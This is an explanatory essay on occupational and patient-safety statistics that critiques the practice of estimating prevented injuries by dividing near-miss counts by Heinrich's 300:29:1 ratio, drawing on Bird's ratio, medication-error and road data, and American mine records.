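# Near misses and the Heinrich safety pyramid as evidence of prevented accidents

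## The argument from near misses to prevented accidents

A near miss is an unplanned event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a wrench falls from a scaffold and lands beside a worker, or a pharmacist notices a wrong dose before the patient takes it. Factories, hospitals and airlines collect reports of such events mainly to learn from them, but they can also use the count to estimate how many injuries they prevented. According to a rule of thumb from the 1930s, one in every 330 accidents causes a major injury. Suppose the staff of a factory catch 660 hazardous events in a year. The safety manager divides 660 by 330 and reports that the safety programme prevented two major injuries.

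The division takes a few seconds. The assumptions behind it are much harder to check, and they start with where the 330 came from.

### Heinrich's pyramid

Herbert William Heinrich was an assistant superintendent in the engineering and inspection division of the Travelers Insurance Company, an American insurer. In a 1929 paper, *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, he complained that insurers' records did little to help engineers prevent accidents. When a worker took the guard off a lathe's gears against orders and was injured, the insurer filed the case under metal-working machines, then lathes, then gears. No code covered disregard of instruction, the category an engineer needed. Heinrich published his book *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931.

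*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) quotes Heinrich's best-known estimate: of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major or lost-time injury. Safety trainers draw these numbers as a triangle or pyramid, with the no-injury accidents at the base. The 300:29:1 severity ratio gives the number of near misses and minor injuries counted for each serious accident. Heinrich derived it from case records that nobody can now inspect, and he seems to have considered it fairly approximate. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a blogger's notes on the 1941 edition, reports that he did not treat the ratio as a law and thought that probably nobody would ever know the exact number of no-injury accidents.

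The top of the pyramid is also milder than the word "major" suggests. Heinrich counted an injury as major if it was reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and as minor if it was a scratch, bruise or cut that needed only first aid. Most of his major injuries were not even fractures. Manuele, a safety engineer and persistent critic of Heinrich, describes a safety director whose company had one death and 30 lost-workday injuries in a year, and who took this as confirmation of the ratio. By Heinrich's definitions, all 31 cases belong in the top tier. The two major injuries in the factory manager's report might be cuts that needed stitches.

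Safety managers adopted the pyramid anyway. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, call its assumptions a cornerstone of occupational safety. They write that firms track small incidents to improve their safety systems, and that regulators use the same numbers to judge how well a site manages its risks. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* lists applications in railways, construction and the chemical industry. A caption in the U.S. Air Force's *Too many incidents* states that 29 minor injuries will occur for every 300 near misses. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* uses the ratio to estimate unrecorded accidents. From the one explosion recorded in Chinese foundries since 2001, it infers that 29 minor-injury and 300 no-injury accidents were "hidden behind" it. The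 factory manager applies the same ratio in the other direction, using harmless events to estimate injuries that never happened.

### Luck and safeguards

The Air Force caption has "near misses" where Heinrich wrote of no-injury accidents. The change matters because people use "near miss" for quite different events. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes two. In one, a patient taking azathioprine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, missed routine blood tests for several months. Nobody intervened, and the patient escaped harm by luck. In the other, a receptionist issued a prescription for one tablet twice a day instead of once, and a chemist who had dispensed to that patient before noticed the error and corrected it.

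A safeguard is any device, rule or person that can stop a failure from causing harm. A caught failure is one that a safeguard detected or stopped before it caused serious harm. The chemist was a safeguard, and the wrong prescription was a caught failure. No safeguard caught the failure with the blood tests, so listing them among a safety programme's successes credits the programme with what was only luck. If 400 of the factory's 660 events were lucky escapes, at most 260 could be prevented accidents, and fewer if some of those 260 were not dangerous. Luck and safeguards can also work together. The chemist may have spotted the error partly because the patient was familiar, in which case a chemist who didn't know the patient might have handed over the tablets.

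Published definitions of a near miss differ. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) includes events in which harm was absent through "chance, prevention, or mitigation". The glossary in WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) restricts the term to incidents that did not reach the patient, which excludes the missed blood tests. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) define near misses as events that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. *Influence of communication determinants on safety commitment in a high-risk workplace* describes a broader usage that also includes unsafe acts and conditions, such as a missing guardrail that nobody has walked near. For *Updating Eindhoven*, Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024) asked healthcare staff, regulators and people from other high-reliability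 industries what a near miss is, and found no clear agreement. Two sites that report the same number of near misses can therefore be counting very different kinds of event.

### From a count to harm averted

Even with a clean list of caught failures, the total is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on exposure, the amount of activity in which events could occur, such as hours worked, flights flown or queries to an AI model. Injury statistics usually correct for exposure. Companies commonly report lost-time injuries per million hours worked, but some use 200,000 hours, and a reader who confuses the two will misjudge the rate by a factor of five. Near-miss totals are often not adjusted for exposure at all.

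The total also depends on reporting intensity, the share of events that people both detect and report. Say the factory has 1,320 hazardous events a year and the staff report half of them. The next year, the company introduces a simpler form and they report every one. The count goes from 660 to 1,320, and the manager announces that the programme prevented twice as many major injuries as the year before, although only the form has changed.

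What the manager wants to know is the harm averted: the harm to expect without a safeguard minus the harm to expect with it. For caught failures, this means taking each one and asking how likely it was to end in harm if the safeguard that stopped it had been absent and all the others had remained. That chance is the conditional probability of harm. If the factory caught N failures, and the i-th had a probability pᵢ of ending in a major injury, then

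expected major injuries averted = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

Dividing by 330 amounts to setting each of these probabilities to 1 in 330, so 660 events correspond to 2 major injuries. If the true average were 1 in 33, the same 660 events would correspond to 20 major injuries. If it were 1 in 33,000, they would correspond to 0.02.

The manager's inference, written out, runs like this:

1. The fixed-ratio premise: the severity ratio stays the same when the number of near misses changes.
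2. The common-cause premise: near misses and serious accidents arise from the same causes.
3. The reporting premise: changes in reported near misses reflect changes in the events themselves.
4. The counterfactual premise: caught events, had nobody caught them, would have led to harm as often as the severity ratio implies.

Conclusion: the number of caught events, divided by the number of accidents per major injury, is the number of major injuries prevented.

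The manager needs the fixed-ratio premise to justify applying Heinrich's figure to this factory in this year. The common-cause premise is the usual reason for expecting the ratio to hold. If slips and crane collapses have different causes, a campaign against slips will reduce slips but not crane collapses, and the ratio will change. The reporting premise lets the manager use the number of reports to measure how many events occurred, but WHO acknowledges that people underreport in healthcare and other sectors.

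Even if those three premises are all true, the conclusion does not follow, because it is about accidents that did not happen and the premises are about accidents that did.

### The missing step

Heinrich's 300 no-injury accidents were events such as slips, falls and flying objects. In each, something moved that should not have, and the event ran to completion without injuring anyone. A caught failure is different because someone or something stopped it before it was complete.

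In his 1929 paper, Heinrich insisted that a cause, an accident and an injury are three separate things. For example, a worker's unsafe practice is the cause, his collision with a fixed object is the accident, and his broken arm is the injury. A supervisor who sees the unsafe practice and stops it has intervened before any collision. Whether the worker would otherwise have broken his arm depends on both the chance that the practice would have led to a collision and the chance that the collision would have broken the arm. The 300:29:1 severity ratio covers only the step from accident to injury, so it is at best an estimate of the second chance.

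In a passage from the 1959 edition that Manuele quotes, Heinrich guessed that research, if it were practicable, might find 500 to 1,000 or more unsafe acts or exposures to mechanical hazards before even one of the 300 narrow escapes. If this is a rate, and the factory's 660 events were all unsafe acts of this sort, they would have led to about one accident of any kind if left alone, with ten-to-one odds that it injured nobody. The estimate of major injuries prevented falls from two to between 0.002 and 0.004. Heinrich had no data for the guess, and nobody should use it as a correction factor. Still, the estimate for the same 660 events falls by a factor of 500 or more only because they were caught one step earlier.

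Dividing by 330 can understate a programme's benefit as well as exaggerate it. Manuele describes a construction worker who rides a hoist to the tenth floor and, within minutes, backs into an unguarded floor opening. Heinrich's ratio would give this man a 10 in 11 chance of no injury at all, which is absurd. If a guardrail had stopped him, it would have averted an almost certain death, but the manager's method would credit it with preventing only 1/330 of a major injury. A site with many catches of this kind would greatly understate the harm it had prevented.

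Some safeguards act after an accident has begun. When a chip of metal flies off a lathe and bounces off a worker's goggles, that is a no-injury accident, and Heinrich's 300 may well include similar events. But his ratio already reflects the goggles' protection, because it describes accidents in workplaces with whatever safeguards they had. The counterfactual premise is about what would have happened without one of those safeguards. A chip flying at a bare eye is surely more likely to cause injury than the ratio implies, but we can't work out from the ratio how much more likely.

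Inferring prevented accidents from near misses requires evidence about what other safeguards stood behind the one that worked, how often those safeguards fail, and how similar events ended when nothing stopped them.

### What people want the counts for

Most near-miss programmes exist to find hazards, and few to estimate how many accidents were prevented. For finding hazards, it hardly matters how often a near miss would otherwise have caused harm. A clinic can learn from a single report that its receptionists can issue a prescription with the wrong dose, and it can fix the procedure without knowing whether one such error in ten or one in ten thousand would have hurt a patient. To learn from a near miss, an organisation needs a good account of the event and someone with the time to act on it. WHO holds that reporting systems should produce learning, and urges caution in drawing conclusions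 from the data.

People can still learn the wrong lesson from a near miss, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley and colleagues showed that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions. A report headed "two major injuries prevented" would seem to encourage that interpretation.

Prediction requires further evidence that places with many near misses and small injuries now will have more serious accidents later. Testing this means following the same places over time. Yorio and Moore did so with American mines, comparing each mine's incidents in one year with its deaths in the next, and found that more incidents went with a higher chance of a death. A forecaster can use this correlation without knowing what any particular incident would have led to. But the forecaster treats a high count as a sign of a dangerous site,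 while the factory manager presents it as an achievement. A large number of catches may come from a dangerous floor, alert staff or a new reporting form, and the total alone doesn't show which.

To measure how many accidents the programme prevented, the manager needs either all four premises or a method that doesn't rely on the pyramid. The obvious method is to compare major injuries per million hours worked before and after the programme began, and to compare that change with the change at similar factories that did not adopt it. This would take several years and a good deal of cooperation from competitors, and it might well be inconclusive in a factory that had few major injuries to begin with.

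## The measured ratios and whether they stay fixed

Safety researchers would like the severity ratio to be fixed because serious harm is rare, and a change in something rare takes years to detect. Suppose a hospital averages four serious medication errors a year, introduces a new checking procedure, and has two the following year. Even if the procedure did nothing, chance would produce two or fewer in nearly one year in four. If harmless errors fell from 1,200 to 600 over the same period, hardly anyone would attribute that to chance. *Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* explains that with a fixed ratio, a hospital could measure the change in harmless errors, which is far easier, and extrapolate to serious harm.

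The factory manager who divides 660 by 330 is making the same extrapolation with Heinrich's numbers, and those numbers have an odd history.

### Heinrich's records

Writers often put Heinrich's sample at 75,000 cases, and some say 50,000. The 75,000 figure is real, but Heinrich used those cases to support a different claim, that unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents, unsafe mechanical or physical conditions cause 10%, and the remaining 2% are unpreventable. In a passage from the first edition that Manuele reproduces, Heinrich says he drew 12,000 cases at random from insurers' closed claims and another 63,000 from plant owners' records. *Occupational Safety and Workmens Compensation* (2021) also links the 75,000 cases to the 88% figure.

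Heinrich went 28 years without giving a sample size for the pyramid. The first three editions mention only "a most interesting and absorbing study", and the fourth, from 1959, describes it as a study of over 5,000 cases. Nothing Manuele quotes from any edition matches the figure of 50,000, which may be the 5,000 with an extra zero.

These totals don't show where the 300 came from. Insurers open a file when someone makes a claim, and nobody makes a claim when a wrench misses them. Plants had supervisors' reports of injuries, but Heinrich admitted that there were few data even on minor injuries, let alone on accidents that injured nobody. He presented the ratio as an estimate from "data now available concerning the frequency of potential-injury accidents", but in the passages Manuele quotes he does not say what the data were. His investigators may have asked injured workers how often the same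 thing had happened to them before, which would fit some of his later wording, but this is a guess. The 300 is exactly ten times the 30 injuries above it in the pyramid, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a count.

Manuele tried to find the research files and failed. Dan Petersen, who wrote a fifth edition with Nestor Roos, told him that he and Roos had worked entirely from the earlier editions. Manuele doubts that the files ever existed. If 5,000 cases followed the ratio, more than 4,500 of them were accidents without an injury, and companies rarely opened files on such events. Heinrich would have had to run a special study to create those records.

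If it did, it contained about 15 major injuries. With so few, even a perfectly random sample would give a wide 95% confidence interval, from about one major injury in 200 accidents to one in 600. So on the most charitable view of Heinrich's evidence, the factory manager's two prevented injuries could be anything from one to three. That range doesn't account for uncertainty about whether a ratio from the 1920s applies to the factory.

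Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents. According to a chart in the 1931 edition, they "all have the same cause". In the second edition, he left out that sentence and described the accidents as similar and "of the same kind". In the third, he added that they involve the same person. Manuele found no explanation for these changes and no mention of new data that might have prompted them.

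The changes matter because each version describes a different group of accidents. "Of the same kind" seems to mean that slips are grouped with slips and falls from a height with other falls from a height, so the 300 harmless slips are evidence about the one bad slip but not about falls from the roof. Adding "the same person" narrows the group much further. A worker who slipped once a week would need more than six years to reach 330 slips, and 5,000 cases would cover only about 15 such workers. No such group could exist for accidents like the fall from the tenth floor. The factory manager's 660 events involved many workers and many kinds of hazard, so Heinrich's later wording does not cover them.

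The records add to the difficulty, because Heinrich needed to know what caused each accident to group accidents by cause. Manuele had read more than 1,700 investigation reports by supervisors and investigation teams, and he found the information on causes inadequate in about 80% of them. In his experience, insurance claims rarely had a space for that information. His reports came from a later period than Heinrich's, and the supervisors of the 1920s may have written better ones, but nobody has offered a reason to think so.

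In *Discussing Heinrich, Part 3* (2011), a reply to Manuele's book on the same subject, a blogger finds nothing strange in an author revising a book over 30 years, and asks why Manuele is so obsessed with exact ratios when "we are safety professionals and not accountants". The blogger's central point is that many similar harmless accidents accompany each harmful one, so a company has many chances to learn before somebody is badly hurt. This still holds as advice on where to look for hazards, even though the files are lost. But a manager who divides 660 by 330 is relying on the exact ratio, and needs to know where it came from.

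### An average or a law

*Heinrich's Local Rationality* (Busch, 2019), a master's thesis at Lund University, compares Heinrich's writings, including many that safety researchers had not had access to, with what recent critics say about him. These critics belong to the "new view" of safety, a school that asks why an action made sense to the person who took it. Busch found that they seldom ask this about Heinrich and that they attribute claims to him that his texts do not support. Busch suspects they treat him this way because a new movement needed someone to cast as a villain.

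The fixed ratio may be one such attribution. In the common version, Heinrich theorised that the ratio was fixed. That version appears in an interview in ISHN's *The safety triangle* with Patrick Yorio, a statistician at the U.S. National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and co-author of the mining study. Busch's later book, *Preventing Industrial Accidents*, treats the triangle as one of Heinrich's own main themes, but discusses fixed ratios and proportional reduction under interpretations and critique.

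Heinrich's wording gives this defence some support, since he wrote "it is estimated" and "in average cases". The 1941 edition also contains a second ratio, 2,553:82:1, 23 pages after the famous one. By that ratio, the factory's 660 events would correspond to a quarter of a major injury. Heinrich is unlikely to have printed both ratios without comment if he believed either was a law of nature.

Heinrich was less careful when he gave practical advice. In the first edition he asked readers to keep in mind that "a careless act occurs approximately 300 times before a serious injury results". Manuele objects to the word "before", and a short calculation shows that an average of one serious injury per 300 careless acts does not mean that 299 harmless acts come first. If each careless act has a 1 in 300 chance of causing a serious injury, regardless of earlier acts, about one worker in ten would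 be injured within the first 30 acts and half by the 208th, while more than a third would still be uninjured after the 300th.

Busch's reading is probably the fairer one overall. If Heinrich offered only a rough average across many workplaces, nothing in his work supports the factory manager's premise that the ratio is fixed at a single factory. *Preventing Industrial Accidents* defends Heinrich against writers who would discard the triangle, arguing that his work was of great importance for safety theory and practice. That importance doesn't justify dividing one factory's near-miss count by 330 to estimate how many accidents were prevented.

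### Bird's 600 and later counts

Frank Bird repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. As director of engineering services at the Insurance Company of North America, he led an analysis of 1,753,498 accidents reported by 297 companies in 21 industrial groups. The companies employed 1.75 million people, who worked more than three billion hours in the period. For each serious injury, Bird arrived at ten minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses. Safety textbooks usually date the study to 1969, which fits better than the 1966 date in some accounts because Bird did not become director until July 1968.

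The 600 near misses in Bird's ratio are less well supported than the enormous sample suggests. If the reports consisted of injuries and property damage in the proportion 1:10:30, they included about 43,000 serious injuries, and the full ratio then implies nearly 26 million near misses. Bird's figure came from interviews, not from company files, which held nothing like that many. Trained supervisors spent some 4,000 hours asking people in confidence about incidents that could have caused injury or damage under slightly different circumstances. That is about eight seconds per employee across the whole workforce, so the interviewers can have reached only a small part of it. The 600 therefore depends on whom they asked, what those people remembered, and what they thought counted as a near miss.

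Later counts use such different categories that readers cannot compare the numbers without the definitions. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published a ratio for the mid-1990s with deaths at the top and no near misses. A 1991 study of accidents in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Simonds, an earlier researcher, had suggested a very rough rule of thumb of one no-injury case for each injury that causes lost working time, and John J. Imre supported it in a thesis on what accidents cost employers.

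| Count | Ratio, most serious first | Most serious category | Lesser categories, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 : 29 : 300 | Any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner | Injury needing only first aid; accident without injury |
| Bird, about 1969 | 1 : 10 : 30 : 600 | Serious injury | Injury needing only first aid; property damage; near miss |
| Simonds and Imre | about 1 : 1 | Injury with lost working time | Accident without injury |
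| Confined spaces, 1991 | 1 : 1.2 | Serious injury or death | Minor injury |
| HSE, mid-1990s | 1 : 207 : 1,402 : 2,754 | Death | Major injury; injury with three or more days lost; minor injury |

If the factory manager used Bird's ratio instead of Heinrich's, the 660 caught events would correspond to about one serious injury rather than two. With Simonds and Imre's rule of thumb, they would correspond to 330.

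That last figure is absurd, and the costs in Imre's thesis suggest why. In Simonds's study the average no-injury case cost $442.59 and the average lost-time injury $223.90. Imre's own figures were $350.50 and $189.74. The no-injury accidents presumably cost more because they wrecked a machine or ruined a batch of goods. The ratios differ by a factor of 300 under the same "no-injury" label. Simonds and Imre were counting accidents expensive enough for an employer to notice, while Heinrich's 300 included any slip that might have ended badly.

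The evidence looks better near the top of the pyramid, because injuries are recorded. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) reports that most countries' statistics, including those of the European Union, show some form of pyramid, with fewer fatal and disabling accidents than mild ones. The pattern is real, but it is weak support for the premise that the ratios are fixed. A pyramid appears wherever severe events are rarer than mild ones, and its proportions can change a great deal without altering its general shape.

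### Where the lines fall

The same HSE injuries from a single year give very different ratios depending on which ones count as serious. If only deaths count, there are 4,363 lesser injuries for each serious one. If major injuries count too, there are 20. Adding injuries with three or more days lost, which comes closer to Heinrich's broad definition of a major injury, lowers the figure to 1.7, compared with Heinrich's 29.

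Speakers at safety meetings redefine Heinrich's categories without noticing. Manuele heard one explain that the 300 were unsafe acts, the 29 serious injuries and the 1 a death. The speaker had changed each category to a more severe outcome or to a cause, but kept the numbers. A company that believed this speaker would expect 29 serious injuries for each death, based on a count of 29 scratches and bruises for each reported injury.

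Gallivan, Taxis and colleagues (2008), in *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?*, generalized the point with a thought experiment about birth weight. In it, a hospital sorts newborn babies into normal, underweight and grossly underweight. Because weight varies continuously, the hospital can produce any ratio it likes by choosing where to set the two thresholds. If it sets the lower threshold at the weight that one baby in 330 falls below, and the upper threshold at the weight that 30 in 330 fall below, it will have 300 normal babies and 29 underweight ones for each grossly underweight one, which is exactly Heinrich's ratio.

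Even if a company sticks to its arbitrary thresholds, the ratio usually won't stay the same from year to year. To extend the example, suppose birth weights follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.4 kg and a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, and the hospital draws its lines at 2.5 kg and 1.5 kg. There will be about 500 underweight babies for each grossly underweight one. If better nutrition then adds 100 grams to every baby, underweight births fall by 37% and grossly underweight births by 56%, so the ratio rises above 700 to 1. The thresholds haven't moved, but the extreme cases have fallen faster than the moderate ones. An analyst who relied on the old ratio would estimate a 37% reduction in the worst cases and miss a third of the actual reduction.

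Real birth weights follow a bell curve less closely at the extremes, and the same may be true of real accidents. The direction of the error from assuming a fixed ratio depends on the shape of the curve and how the improvement changes it. The ratio stays fixed only if a safety measure reduces mild and severe events by the same percentage, and there is no general reason to expect that.

### Two hazards with one ratio

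Most workplaces have more than one hazard, and hazards differ in how many near misses they produce for each major accident. For example, a hypothetical factory has two hazards. Hazard A, a slippery corridor, produces 900 near misses and 1 major accident a year. Hazard B, an old crane, produces 100 near misses and 4 major accidents a year. Together they produce 1,000 near misses and 5 major accidents, a ratio of 200:1. The company then lays a better floor in the corridor, which halves both the near misses and the major accidents from hazard A.

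| | Near misses before | Near misses after | Major accidents before | Major accidents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 900 | 450 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hazard B | 100 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Whole factory | 1,000 | 550 | 5 | 4.5 |

Near misses have fallen by 45% and major accidents by 10%. A manager who applied the old ratio of 200:1 would divide the drop of 450 near misses by 200 and claim 2.25 major accidents prevented a year, when the true figure is 0.5. The old ratio was accurate for the year in which the manager measured it, but the new floor has changed it to about 122:1.

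The same method can also underestimate the number of accidents prevented. If the company had left the corridor alone and halved the near misses and accidents from the crane (hazard B), total near misses would have fallen by 5%, from 1,000 to 950. The manager would have claimed to have prevented a quarter of an accident, when the actual number was 2. A company that judges its safety spending by the near-miss count will therefore fix the floor rather than the crane, although the crane causes most of the injuries.

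The general case takes a line of algebra. Suppose hazard i leads to rᵢ major accidents per near miss, and a safety programme removes dᵢ near misses from it. Let r be the average for the whole site. Then

accidents the manager claims = r × (d₁ + d₂ + …)

accidents actually prevented = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + …

In the example, r is 5 in 1,000, or 0.005, but the ratio for hazard A alone is 1 in 900, or about 0.0011, and every near miss that the programme removed came from hazard A. The two lines agree if every hazard has the same chance of turning a near miss into a major accident. They also agree if the programme cuts near misses from every hazard by the same percentage. If the company had halved the near misses from both hazards, the manager would have correctly claimed 2.5 accidents prevented. Otherwise the lines agree only by coincidence. Safety programmes seldom work evenly across hazards, because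 a floor, a guardrail or a training course targets a particular hazard.

If the 330 accidents must be "of the same kind", as Heinrich's later wording says, the manager should keep a separate ratio for each hazard, 900:1 for the corridor and 25:1 for the crane. Those ratios would have given the right answer, but splitting the data leaves very few major accidents in each part. The corridor's ratio rests on a single accident. If that accident was a matter of chance, the 95% confidence interval for the corridor's true ratio runs from roughly 160:1 to 36,000:1. The manager can pool all the hazards and get a steady ratio that gives wrong answers whenever the mix changes, or separate them and get ratios too uncertain to use. A single factory with five major accidents a year has too few to avoid this problem, though very large employers, or whole industries that share their records, can have enough.

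Using separate ratios also means assuming that safety measures make events less frequent, but many make them less harmful instead. If a company hangs a net under a scaffold, just as many people fall, but fewer of them die. Major accidents decline and near misses increase, because some falls that would have been fatal are now near misses. A manager who treats near misses as a proxy for deaths will conclude that the site has become more dangerous.

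Gallivan and colleagues illustrated the opposite case, in which a measure prevents only the milder harm, with a version of Russian roulette. The revolver has one live cartridge, two blanks and three empty chambers. Over many rounds, deaths, powder burns and harmless clicks occur in a very consistent ratio of 1:2:3. If someone tries to make the game safer by replacing one blank with an empty chamber, burns fall by half and harmless clicks increase by a third, but the player's chance of dying is still one in six. The original ratio was consistent because of how the gun was loaded, so its consistency gave no information about what would happen if the loading changed.

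Gallivan and colleagues also describe how reducing minor events could make serious ones more likely. Suppose a hospital prevents so many minor surgical errors that trainees rarely see an experienced surgeon correct one. Later in their careers, when a minor error does occur, they may be less able to stop it from killing the patient. This is speculation, and the paper gives no data for it. But a fixed ratio would rule this effect out, which is a strong assumption to make about surgery.

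### Hospital, road and insurance data

Thought experiments can show only that a ratio might change. Gallivan and colleagues examined three data sets to see whether it does. They plotted each set as points in an equilateral triangle, with each corner standing for one of three categories of event. A single point can represent all three proportions because they add up to one. A point in the centre means that a third of the events fall in each category, and a point close to a corner means that nearly all of them fall in that corner's category. If the severity ratio were fixed, all the points would coincide, apart from chance variation.

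The first plot groups patients who came to an accident and emergency department by type of accident. Each group's point shows how many went home without admission and how many fared worse. The points are widely scattered, and self-inflicted gunshot wounds have a high death toll. As in the two-hazard factory, but with many more hazards, the overall ratio depends on the mix of injuries the hospital sees. The plot does not yet show whether the ratio changes for any one type of injury.

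Gallivan and colleagues searched for all original studies that sorted hospital medication errors into at least three levels of actual or potential harm and described their methods well enough for a reader to judge them. They excluded studies that relied on spontaneous incident reports, because staff are known to underreport. They plotted 11 studies and calculated the average, with a 95% confidence region around it. That region did not overlap with the region for any of the 11 studies, so a hospital that took the average ratio from the literature would have been using a figure that fitted none of the hospitals studied.

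Part of this disagreement must come from the definitions. Researchers who judge the potential harm of a wrong dose will differ over what counts as moderate or severe, and the studies also covered different types of error. Gallivan and colleagues concede that the criteria may have differed, but answer that a ratio that varies with the criteria is not constant. This means a hospital shouldn't borrow a ratio from another study, but it doesn't show that the ratio would change within one hospital that kept its definitions the same. A defender of the fixed ratio could reasonably ask for a test of that.

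The road data come much closer to it. In Great Britain the police fill in a standard form for every reported road accident that causes an injury, and Gallivan and colleagues used the annual figures from 1993 to 2003. Over those 11 years, the share of serious accidents shrank and the share of minor ones grew, while the share of fatal accidents stayed roughly the same. The change is easy to miss because the plotted points form a tight cluster, but enlarging the cluster shows that they lie in order of date. The samples were so large that the confidence regions were about the size of the symbols on the plot, so chance cannot explain the drift.

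These figures refute the claim that all three proportions are constant, even with stable definitions and excellent records. But the share of accidents that were fatal stayed nearly constant, which supports the ratio and deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose an official had calculated the ratio of all injury accidents to fatal ones in 1993, and used it to estimate deaths ten years later from the total number of accidents. The estimate would not have been far wrong. The same method would have overestimated serious accidents, and so missed some of the improvement. The official could not have known from the 1993 figures which of the two ratios would last.

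Even the stable part of the road data is weak evidence that a factory's ratios will stay fixed. A country's roads combine a very large number of hazards, and the mix changes slowly, whereas a factory can change its mix in a weekend by laying a new floor. The plot also tests only the upper part of the pyramid, because its lowest category is an accident with a minor injury and it contains no near misses.

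American insurance claims show a larger shift. Manuele cites National Council on Compensation Insurance figures showing that the frequency of workers' compensation claims fell by 54.7% between 1991 and 2008. Small claims fell much faster than large ones. Between 1999 and 2003, in constant dollars, claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as claims worth less than $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. If the smallest claims had fallen by 30%, an insurer that assumed the same reduction for the largest would have been wrong, because those would have fallen by only about 6%.

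Manuele thinks these figures clearly refute the idea that fewer accidents mean proportionately fewer severe ones. They are good evidence, though a little weaker than he suggests, because the cost of a claim is an imperfect measure of how severe an injury was. If medical prices rose faster than prices in general, the same broken leg could move from a cheaper category to a more expensive one between 1999 and 2003, and severe injuries would seem to have fallen less than they did. This could explain some of the gap, but it would take a very steep rise in medical prices over four years to explain a fivefold difference.

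Oil and gas companies have had the same problem with deaths, whose count doesn't depend on prices. In a 2010 conference paper for the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Martin Anderson and Michael Denkl reported that Heinrich's values held only for a large dataset covering a broad range of activities. They also reported that the industry's deaths had stopped declining over the previous five to eight years, while minor accidents had fallen significantly. A company that used a fixed ratio to convert its fall in minor accidents into lives saved would have reported progress during those years, even though deaths across the industry were not falling.

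## Whether near misses and serious accidents share causes

Minor accidents in the oil and gas industry fell for years while deaths did not, and one explanation is that the two have different causes. But Heinrich wrote, in a passage that Manuele quotes, that the predominant causes of no-injury accidents and major injuries are, "in average cases, identical". Without this common-cause premise, a count of slips has no obvious bearing on deaths under a crane.

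People often confuse the premise that near misses and serious accidents share causes with a claim about correlation, that workplaces with more minor events have more deaths, and a claim about prevention, that removing minor events removes deaths. All three could be true, but none implies the others.

Suppose roofers at two firms fall only because they don't clip on their harnesses. One firm repairs bungalows and has 40 falls a year, none of them fatal. The other works on tower blocks and has four falls a year, two of them fatal. The firm with fewer falls has all the deaths, even though every fall has the same cause. Wright's doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), gives a railway example. Drivers may pass red signals for the same reasons at many places, but they can hit another train only where the track layout lets one cross their path.

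A correlation between minor injuries and deaths also does not guarantee that preventing the injuries will prevent the deaths. A mine with a thousand workers will have more burnt fingers in its canteen than a mine with ten, and more deaths underground, because more people work there. Across many mines, canteen burns would predict deaths fairly well, but preventing the burns would not prevent the deaths.

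Even if minor and serious events share a cause and rise and fall together, a company can reduce the minor ones without reducing the serious ones. Adding a guard to an unguarded saw would prevent both nicks and amputations, but giving workers thicker gloves may prevent most of the nicks and none of the amputations.

### Deaths in American mines

The best evidence on correlation comes from Yorio and Moore, who used unusually detailed records from American mines. Mines must report deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events to a federal regulator, and each mine keeps the same identification number from year to year. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines that were active for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. Nearly half were sand and gravel pits, about a quarter stone quarries and mines, and a fifth coal mines. In any given year, a mine had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of at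 least one death, with 668 such cases in total.

Mines averaged 5.48 lost-time injuries (including injuries that led to restricted duty) in the year before a death, compared with 0.53 at mines that went on to have no death. Most of this tenfold gap was due to mine size. Per 200,000 hours worked, the rates were 3.62 and 1.70, or about two to one. For events that injured nobody, the gap was fifteenfold in raw counts and nearly sevenfold per hour worked.

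Yorio and Moore then estimated how much each extra event in one year changed the odds of a death in the next. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the number that multiplies them. A death at a mine in a given year is rare enough that its odds and probability are almost the same. An odds ratio of 1.08 would raise a mine's chance of a death from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 278, and one of 6.63 would raise it to about 1 in 46.

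They first calculated these ratios for each type of event alone. Then they put all four types and the hours worked at the mine into one model, so that each ratio compares mines of similar size with similar numbers of the other events.

| Type of event in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with hours and other events controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
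| Lost-time injury | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The controls removed most of the apparent effect. Hours worked were themselves a strong predictor of deaths. A mine with twice the hours had an estimated 70% or so higher odds of a death. Without that control, a disabling injury is partly a sign of a big mine. Among mines of similar size with similar numbers of other events, an extra lost-time injury barely helped predict a death the next year, although companies track lost-time injuries most often.

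These figures also don't support the idea that a fixed number of minor events is equivalent to one serious event. Yorio and Moore estimate that about 83 events without injury have the same effect as one disabling injury, apparently by dividing 6.63 by 0.08. But odds ratios multiply, so two events raise the odds by a factor of 1.08 × 1.08, and about 25 events are enough to reach 6.63. With the controls included, about 16 are enough to reach 1.37.

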